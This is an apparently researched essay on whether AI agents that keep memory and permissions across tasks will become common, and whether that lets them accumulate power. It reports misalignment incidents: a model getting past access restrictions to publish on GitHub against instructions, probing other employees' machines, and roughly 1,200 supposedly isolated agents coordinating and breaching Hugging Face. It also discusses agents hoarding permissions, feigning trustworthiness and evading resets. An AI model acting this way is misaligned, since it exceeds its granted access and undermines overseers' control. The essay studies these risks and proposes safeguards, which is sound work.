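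On this view, a system can contain a great deal of knowledge about the world without having lasting goals in it. It can also improve without keeping a record of its own past, because developers can gather experience from many copies, train a better version centrally and distribute it. Drexler accepted that people could build unified agents with open-ended goals, but he saw no compelling value in them that services couldn't provide.

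For the conference, one service would compare venues, another would draft invitations and a third would check the budget. The organiser would choose among the results, and an ordinary database would store the unpaid bills. No service would need to keep any information about the conference after returning its result.

Gwern Branwen anticipated one reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because waiting for a person is slow, and that agents also learn better because they can choose what to investigate. Drexler's services can act, so the argument doesn't fully apply to them, but it does apply to the organiser, who has to decide which service to call next and pass information between services. An agent that remembers the conference can do this coordination faster than a busy person can.

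Another reply is that dividing work into services loses information. The venue service may detect that a hotel manager is unreliable but return only a price. A designer can add fields for warnings, but only for the kinds they foresee. But organisations often accept worse handovers in exchange for clearer limits on who may do what, and they may do the same with agents.

The products of 2026 count against Drexler's claim about value. Meta, OpenAI and Google sell or give away agents that keep context, which suggests they expect customers to want them. His account of how the work gets done fits these products better. A dot can pass parts of a job to other agents, which may keep nothing afterwards, and Abnormal AI's service runs tens of thousands of separate email investigations a day. A likely arrangement is therefore one persistent agent that keeps context about its user and delegates tasks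 to many disposable ones. Whether continuity is "the norm" in such a system depends on whether one counts all the agents or only those that users deal with directly.

### Products, users, runs or hours

A hypothetical company has two AI systems. One classifies 10,000 documents a day, spending 30 seconds on each and carrying nothing over from one to the next. The other gives each of the 20 employees a personal agent with a memory. Each agent runs six times a day for 50 minutes at a time.

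| What one counts | Total | With continuity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Employees with an agent | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Runs a day | 10,120 | 120 | 1% |
| Agent hours a day | 183 | 100 | 55% |

The company is the same in every row. A journalist could truthfully report either that all of its employees use agents with continuity or that 99% of its agent runs have no continuity.

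The evidence is strongest for products. Codex, Muse and Dots can carry information from one task to later ones, and so can the ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The evidence for business platforms is more mixed. Snowflake's agents, for example, keep a conversation thread, but it may not extend to unrelated work.

Default settings are the best available evidence of how common memory is among users, since people often leave defaults alone. Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default when it launched the feature in August 2025. A later feature that lets Gemini draw on Gmail and other Google apps was off by default at launch. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory of recent chats to free users in June 2025. Those who already had memory on got the new version automatically, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where users had to opt in. Anthropic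 gave Claude a memory, which it described as optional, for business customers in September 2025 and for individual subscribers a month later.

Those were the settings at launch, and any of the three companies may have changed them since. The defaults also don't show how many people have memory on, because some users switch it off, use temporary chats or never sign in. There appears to be no public figure for the share of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini users who have memory enabled.

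There is no good evidence on what share of runs use state from earlier tasks, and it is hard to define which runs should count. If an assistant puts a short profile of its user into every prompt, every reply technically draws on earlier state, including an answer about the boiling point of water. A stricter test would count a run only if the agent would have acted differently without the stored information. Companies could estimate this by repeating a sample of runs with the memory removed, but usage reports so far count tasks, actions and hours instead.

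There is better data on how long agents work, but it doesn't separate agents that remember earlier tasks from those that don't. At OpenAI, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5 workdays, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and more than 10% had at least 16. Some of those hours may come from agents that help the same researcher every day and would benefit from keeping notes, but others may come from a researcher starting 16 copies of an experiment and deleting 15 of them.

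OpenAI's researchers are also far from typical. OpenAI puts the 90th-percentile researcher's usage at $23,000 a day at list prices, and few other employers would spend that much on one person's agents.

### How far extrapolation goes

The usual way to date long tasks is to count how many times the horizon has to double:

doublings needed = log₂(target length / current length)

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to double 1.3 times to reach a 40-hour working week and 3.4 times to reach a month of full-time work (167 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year). If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in about 5 months and 167 hours in about 12. If it doubles every seven months, close to the long-run pace since 2019, it would take about 9 and 24 months respectively.

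AI models may already have reached a time horizon of a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on the November update from Kinniment and colleagues. The update puts recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four months after METR's May estimate of at least 16 hours, so models reached a week roughly when expected at the faster rate. This is a weak check on the rate, because the May estimate was only a minimum and METR has since changed its tasks.

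Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure with a different method. He used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate, in a chart Naam reproduces, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Both figures are based on success on benchmarks.

A month-long task is about 2.1 doublings from a 40-hour one. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, agents would reach that length around April 2027 at the faster rate and November 2027 at the slower one. At the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) calculated for the period since 2024, they would reach it in about six months, around March 2027.

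The real-work figures start much lower. Naam's adjusted estimate for OpenAI's agents is 16 minutes at 80% success. A 40-hour week is 150 times as long, or 7.2 doublings, which would take 26 to 51 months at the same two rates. At 50% success, the rough horizon calculated earlier from OpenAI's October results is 2 hours 13 minutes, so a 40-hour week is 4.2 doublings away.

| Starting point | Success rate | To a 40-hour week | To a 167-hour month |
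|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests in May, 16 hours | 50% | 5–9 months | 12–24 months |
| METR's tests in November, about 40 hours | 50% | Reached | 7–14 months |
| OpenAI's own work in October, 2 hours 13 minutes | 50% | 15–29 months | 22–44 months |
| OpenAI's own work in October, 16 minutes | 80% | 26–51 months | 33–65 months |

Only rows with the same success rate are comparable. A comparison of METR's 40 hours with Naam's 16 minutes would mix the gap between tests and real work with the gap between 50% and 80% success rates.

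The ranges in the last two rows also assume that performance on real work doubles as fast as performance on METR's tests. Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which steady exponential growth would close quickly, but he doubts that performance on real work is growing that fast. OpenAI's figures implied 1.3-fold growth in seven months, as calculated earlier. At that rate, reaching a 40-hour week at 80% success would take about 11 years. The figures are too crude for a forecast that long, but they show how much the answer depends on the assumed rate.

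Nobody knows whether the faster rate will last. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, progress could slow when companies can no longer increase their spending as quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise attributes most of the company's acceleration in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he also thinks that as early as 2027 AI could help find improvements in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. That could speed progress up again.

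Forecasters have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. November's figure, about a working week, is near the top of her January range.

These calculations estimate when a model might succeed at a task of a given length, not when agents will normally carry state from task to task. The insurer could still delete the agent's files when a long task is done, and the medication helper didn't need to handle long tasks at all. At most, the calculations suggest when employers could start giving agents jobs so large that re-explaining the work and dealing with loose ends would become a serious nuisance.

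### What could slow adoption

Price is becoming less of an obstacle. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost. The new model's standard token prices are only 20% lower, so most of the saving must come from using fewer tokens. If other long tasks show similar savings, an agent that is too expensive to keep running this year may be affordable next year.

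Failures raise the price again. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November, gives agents realistic work in 11 fields, from chip design to law, with a limit of eight hours per task. In finance, for instance, the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Claude Opus 5.5 came first by completing 12% of the tasks at an average of $51.41 each, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Counting the failed attempts, that comes to about $428 per completed task:

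$51.41 / 0.12 ≈ $428

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% of tasks at $16.29 per attempt, or about $149 per completed task. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which tasks the agent got right. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra ranks first without the three fields where the filters were active. Every model scored zero in law, so employers have little reason to use one for ongoing legal work yet.

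An assistant with a memory could be useful even though agents score low on eight-hour jobs. Remembering a user's allergies and suggesting dinner is much easier than the work of a GDPx agent. Poor reliability should therefore slow the spread of job-like agents more than the spread of memory in general.

Models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in the same test. An employer can limit the damage from a bounded job by deleting its sandbox afterwards, but with a persistent agent, the employer also has to check the notes and permissions that remain. A company that can't do this may reasonably allow agents but switch off their memory.

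There are no good public figures on how many employers make that choice. Regional restrictions, such as the European exclusions for Dots and Spark, are easier to see. European data-protection law also gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Complying is harder if an agent has copied a customer's details into its own notes, especially if it has since summarized them together with details about other people.

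Pauses at AI companies have had little effect on continuity so far. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026). It paused again on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. The September pause covered training of OpenAI's most capable models and their use with tools inside the company.

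OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that internal use of the models resumed the same day.

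OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, two days before the pause ended. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, an already released model, so pausing work on the newest models didn't keep the company from selling always-on agents. Memory, timers and permissions are mostly features of the harness, and developers can add them without training a new model. A failure specific to long-running agents can delay them more directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company withdrew from internal use until it had stronger safeguards.

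On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company, too, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

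These delays are short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Even if all progress stopped during them, at 3.6 months per doubling, 11 days would set progress back by a tenth of a doubling and six weeks by less than four-tenths. A longer restriction could matter much more. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on a capability limit that none of them would pass until they can monitor their models better, but they have made no such agreement. Amodei wants federal law to require independent testing and let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model.

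Such rules could stop task horizons from growing without stopping the spread of continuity, since models already on sale can keep notes and wake on a timer. Companies that couldn't release a more capable model might put more effort into memory. To slow continuity, a government or employer would have to restrict what agents may store, how long their permissions last, or which accounts they may use unattended.

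Companies may also keep their strongest models for internal use. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say that some unreleased models may never reach the public. Both companies still release models, and OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale on 17 November. If the best models stayed inside the companies, agents doing month-long work could become common there well before anyone else could use one.

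### Judgements as of December 2026

If "the norm" means more than half, the answer depends on what is counted. The odds below are rough judgements because nobody publishes data tracking any of these shares over time.

Carrying state from task to task is already the norm among the leading consumer assistants and personal agents. It will probably be a standard option in business agent products by the end of 2027, though many customers will leave it off for high-volume work.

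Given the defaults at launch, more than half of regular ChatGPT and Gemini users probably have some memory switched on already (perhaps a three-in-four chance). Agents that also act unprompted are still a product for early adopters. There is about a one-in-four chance that most regular users of the main assistants will have one switched on by the end of 2028.

Today, stored information from an earlier task almost certainly changes what the agent does in only a minority of runs. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that it will do so in most runs by the end of 2028. The share could stay low even if everyone has a persistent assistant, because cheap services that classify documents or check emails can add millions of runs without needing a memory.

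Under the same strict test, agents with cross-task continuity have about even odds of accounting for most agent working time by the end of 2028. Long projects and repeated work for the same person take up many agent hours, and both benefit when an agent keeps what it has learned. The main uncertainty is how developers will use cheaper computing. If they mostly start hundreds of temporary copies to work on one problem, most of the hours will go to agents that forget everything when the problem is solved.

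## Does carrying state across tasks let agents accumulate power?

Carrying state from task to task could let agents accumulate power, but only if several other conditions hold. The best-known incidents of 2026 don't show it happening. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money, computing capacity, infrastructure and influence over people.

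The agents in question are only slightly misaligned. None of them is plotting to take over a company or a country, but each takes a little more than its work requires. For these small excesses to become a serious problem, four premises have to hold:

- The agent leans, even slightly, towards gaining resources or influence.
- Something it gains in one task is still usable in the next.
- Nobody resets the agent or notices what it has gained.
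- Many agents lean the same way, so their gains add up.

Carrying state across tasks establishes only the second premise. Whether the others hold depends on how developers train agents, how carefully people supervise them, and how many agents run on the same few models.

### The same lean with and without a reset

Suppose a company's agent does 100 office tasks a month. In two of them, it asks for broader access than it needs, and a busy manager agrees. For example, it requests access to the whole finance folder when it has to correct one budget, so that it won't have to ask again later.

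The table shows how many unneeded permissions the agent would hold under four arrangements.

| What happens to unneeded permissions | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They end with each task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They last, but a monthly review removes half | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| They last, but a monthly review removes a tenth | 2 | 13 | 18 |
| They last, and nobody reviews them | 2 | 24 | 72 |

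The agent behaves identically in every row. With a monthly review, the number levels off at

2 × (1 − c) / c

where c is the share of unneeded permissions that each review removes.

In this version, the gains only add up. They would be more worrying if having unneeded permissions helped the agent get more. Suppose that every ten unneeded permissions lead to one more each month, perhaps because managers assume that an agent with wide access has earned it. Without reviews, the agent would hold about 43 unneeded permissions after a year and about 600 after three. A monthly review that removes half of them would still keep the number at about two.

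The number of permissions an agent holds is only a rough guide to its power, because one permission to make payments may matter more than six hundred to open old spreadsheets.

One such agent is also a small problem for one company. If 10,000 companies use the same model, their agents will probably have the same tendency, because they share weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Even then, the agents' permissions amount to a large concentration of power only if the agents use them towards the same end, or if somebody gains control of many agents at once.

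### Why agents with different goals might lean the same way

The classic argument that agents with different goals would all tend to acquire resources is that resources are useful for almost any goal. An agent that schedules deliveries and one that searches for new drugs could both do more with extra computing capacity. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even systems with harmless goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

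Carlsmith makes a narrower claim about systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He expects such a system to seek power by default if its goals are flawed. In 2021 he put the chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Those estimates cover power-seeking in general, whether or not the systems carry memories between tasks.

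A simple version of this behaviour appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a virtual world with movable blocks and ramps. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used them to climb over walls.

Carlsmith treats the link between flawed goals and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false. Developers penalise power-seeking they can see, so training might produce agents that never consider seeking power. He thinks this would be hard to achieve in a system that understands that more power would help it.

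He also points out that whether people seek power depends on how much effort it takes. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. Durable state can make the effort more worthwhile for an agent. An extra server is worth little to an agent that will lose it in ten minutes, but much more to one that can use it in its next thousand tasks. Continuity could therefore strengthen an agent's tendency to seek power, provided the agent gives any weight to later tasks.

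The office agent may ask for broad access without any such reasoning, simply because agents with broad access finished more tasks in training. Models from different companies could share this habit if they all trained on similar tasks.

### Stored state and lasting goals

Durable state is what an agent can use later, and a lasting goal is an outcome it aims to bring about later. An agent can have either one without the other.

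The office agent has lasting permissions but no plans beyond its current task. Conversely, a model could have the goal of increasing its influence over many years even if its operators wiped its memory every night. The goal would be in its weights, so each new run would start with it. The model might well repeat the previous day's actions without remembering them.

An agent with both could make plans that neither of these can. It could behave perfectly for six months to win its manager's trust, keep track of the permissions it gained, and use them when the manager stopped checking.

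In the 2024 *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen and colleagues focus on agents' goals. They define a long-term planning agent as one that prefers the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. If people can withhold the reward such an agent seeks, a capable enough agent has a reason to take control away from them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that safety tests would reveal this, since the agent could behave well during testing, and they want governments to prohibit the most capable agents of this kind. Because their definition is based on planning, a law that used it could fail to cover the office agent. Limiting memory instead could leave out a long-term planner that keeps nothing from one day to the next.

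In a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers why a model would have goals that reach beyond anything it was trained on. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the results of its actions. If training lasts six months, no episode can be longer than six months, and most are far shorter.

A model can still learn a goal that extends past the episode. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, it might learn to want coins only within those ten minutes or for all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Carlsmith thinks the time-limited goal may be harder to learn. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care whether the problem gets solved afterwards.

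Training doesn't directly reward the longer-term goal, and it discourages that goal whenever pursuing it lowers the score. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter gets no marks, so training makes such behaviour less likely. Developers can deliberately create such situations. This method becomes less reliable once a model understands how its training works, because the model could then pass up the long-term option to avoid being changed.

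One experiment uses a setup that resembles an agent carrying state from day to day. Each day the agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and training is supposed to treat every day as a separate episode. Simple agents trained with one standard method learned to take the point. Some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, learned to give points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though Q-learning ignores rewards in later episodes.

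Developers therefore can't assume that ending an episode each evening removes every incentive for an agent to prepare for the next day. Shared memory could also create this incentive. If an agent's notes from Monday's training task can raise its score on Tuesday's, training might teach it to prepare for tasks it hasn't received yet. Developers may want this in a useful assistant, but there is a risk that the agent learns to accumulate access and influence as well as helpful notes.

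### Would a week of training teach long-range ambition?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that current training leads to long-range ambition by default. Speaking for himself and not for Google in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that companies would run reinforcement learning over tasks lasting "a week or a month at most", not a year. Wiblin, who interviewed him, gives only the one-week limit in his summary of the episode.

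Shah expects a model trained this way to learn to get a high score by the end of the week, and to cheat if that helps. Taking over the world would make sense only for a goal with a much longer horizon. He grants that a model that learns to deceive on short tasks might also deceive on long ones. He finds that plausible enough to work on preventing, but doesn't think people should expect it by default.

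Some readers questioned the time limit. In a comment on *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a post that reproduces the interview, one reader lists the one-week horizon with three question marks after it. In another reply, a reader cites a July 2026 post in which OpenAI describes models that may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks", and asks whether companies building models to run for weeks are also training them on tasks longer than a week.

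They may be, but we can't tell from OpenAI's post, because it gives the length of runs and not of training episodes. A model trained on one-day tasks could run for three weeks if its harness kept summarising its progress. Even training on month-long tasks would stay within the longer limit Shah gave in the interview.

Carlsmith's work suggests two stronger replies. One is that the limit may not last. He expected short-term goals to reduce the danger, but he also expected demand for agents with long-term goals, because people will want AI to run factories, manage scientific experiments and achieve political aims. That demand would give companies a reason to train agents on longer tasks.

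The other reply is that a model may learn in training to measure time in steps rather than days. Suppose developers train an agent on tasks that take up to 1,000 actions and less than a week. A customer then uses it for a nightly job that needs five actions. It would take 200 nights to reach 1,000 actions, so an agent that learned to pursue goals over less than a week in training could pursue them over more than six months in use. Nobody knows whether models generalise like this, but Carlsmith thinks that uncertainty about how models measure time makes goals that outlast an episode more likely.

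Shah's objection also does not rule out the office agent's behaviour. A model with no long-term ambitions may still take extra access to score well this week, and that access remains unless someone removes it. Such an agent is much less dangerous than a patient planner because it has no reason to save its permissions for a later attempt to take control. But an attacker who hijacked it would get all the access it had collected, as would a more ambitious model that the operator later installed in its place.

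Shah adds that well-aligned models will also take steps like acquiring resources, since most such steps make sense whatever the goal. An agent that needs a second server to finish a calculation should ask for one. The warning sign is an agent keeping the server after the calculation is done.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI's July post describes a general-purpose model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then let some staff use it under monitoring and found that it behaved in ways the company's tests had not detected.

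Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached a limit on what they could do, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then published its results on GitHub.

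OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent given a rule on the first day would therefore be less likely to follow it on the fifth, even without intending to break it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause a run and alert the user. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. All of this is OpenAI's own assessment, including its report of no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

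One of the minor cases comes closest to the first premise. When a computing resource disappeared, the model began exploring its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. OpenAI found no good reason for this. It looks like a tendency to seek more access than the task required, though a confused search for the missing resource would look much the same.

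The Hugging Face incident, also in July 2026, involved far more agents. During a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been sharing messages with one another. According to METR, the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

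These cases support parts of the argument. The paused model shows that an agent can pursue a goal past the limits people set. The Hugging Face agents show that many copies can work together without permission, and that operators can be wrong about whether their agents are isolated. Such a mistake can undermine resets, because wiping each agent's own memory achieves little if the agents can leave messages somewhere the operator doesn't wipe.

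But in both cases the agents were doing assigned work. The paused model published a result, as the benchmark's rules required, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to do well on a test. Neither account describes agents that gained something in one task, kept it, and used it to gain more in a later, unrelated one. The incidents are evidence of persistence and coordination within a task, which an agent could display even if it forgot everything when the task ended.

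### Power without memory

Agents can also shift power without carrying any state between tasks. Suppose 10,000 companies let agents running on the same model choose between two equally good suppliers, and each company makes 200 such purchases a year. A slight bias in the model leads the agents to pick the first supplier 51% of the time.

Within one company, the preference means two extra orders a year for the first supplier, when chance alone would typically move the count by about seven. No manager would notice. Across all the companies, the same preference moves 20,000 orders:

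10,000 × 200 × 0.01 = 20,000

The result would be the same if the operators erased every agent's state after each purchase, because the supplier keeps the money. The second premise still holds, but what lasts is in the outside world. The supplier also gains the power here, not the agents, unless the supplier itself depends on agents that share the preference.

Short-lived copies can also leave useful things for one another. OpenAI quickly closed the submission its model had made to the public benchmark, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, a different company's model, which found the submission, built on its method and credited it. The method was an improvement in training technique and did no obvious harm, but the case shows that one agent's unauthorised action can help another agent that shares no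 memory with it.

Memory still makes some plans much easier. Many copies of an agent without memory can all make the same small choice, but they would struggle with a plan in which a later step depends on a promise somebody made earlier. To carry it out, they would have to leave records where later copies could find them, and people could find those records too. Private memory also helps an agent gain power from knowledge specific to one organization, such as which manager approves requests without reading them.

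*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how AI could gain power even if agents have no memory and don't seek power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. These changes could reinforce one another. For example, a government that no longer relies on taxes from wages might do less to protect voters from companies that no longer need workers.

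Carrying state across tasks could speed up gradual disempowerment. After three years, an agent may have stored more about a company's customers, suppliers and unwritten rules than any employee knows, which would make it expensive to replace. The company may then put up with behaviour it would have rejected in the first month. The agent has gained influence without trying to, and deleting its memory would hurt the company more than the agent. But the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if agents kept nothing between tasks. Signs of it would therefore not be evidence that stored state was the cause.

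### What a history lets people inspect

Continuity can also make misbehaviour easier to detect. Each of the office agent's requests looks fairly reasonable on its own, but a manager who sees the agent's whole history can find 24 permissions that it no longer uses. With disposable agents, evidence of the same tendency would be scattered across hundreds of separate sessions, which someone would have to combine to detect it.

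This advantage depends on good records, which an operator can keep without letting the agent remember anything. The operator could log every action and permission where people can read them but the agent can't, and still wipe the agent's memory after each task. The log also shouldn't be the agent's own notes, because an agent with something to hide could leave it out, and even an honest agent may record only what it expects to need.

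Records have to cover enough agents as well as enough time. In the example of the two suppliers, an auditor who saw only one company's purchases would find nothing, even with a perfect log. Across all two million purchases, chance would typically move a supplier's total by only about 700, so 20,000 extra orders would stand out. Competing companies rarely share such data, but the model's developer might be able to run the same comparison in tests.

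Ding and colleagues propose rules to limit the power that agents accumulate when they do keep state. Processing a stored item should not give it more authority or make it usable for more people or purposes. Deleting the item should also delete whatever the agent derived from it. Under these rules, permission to open the finance folder for one budget would not become permission to use it for every later task.

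Developers have to build such rules into persistent agents. Ding and colleagues find that researchers have worked more on helping agents store and retrieve state than on making them give it up.

Permissions are the easiest kind of state to take back. The company could let the office agent remember how the finance team likes its budgets laid out, but end its folder access after each correction. The agent would keep most of the benefit of continuity without holding any permissions it doesn't need. Influence over people is harder to reset. If the manager has approved the agent's requests for two years without trouble, she may keep approving them without reading them, even after the company deletes the agent's memories of her.
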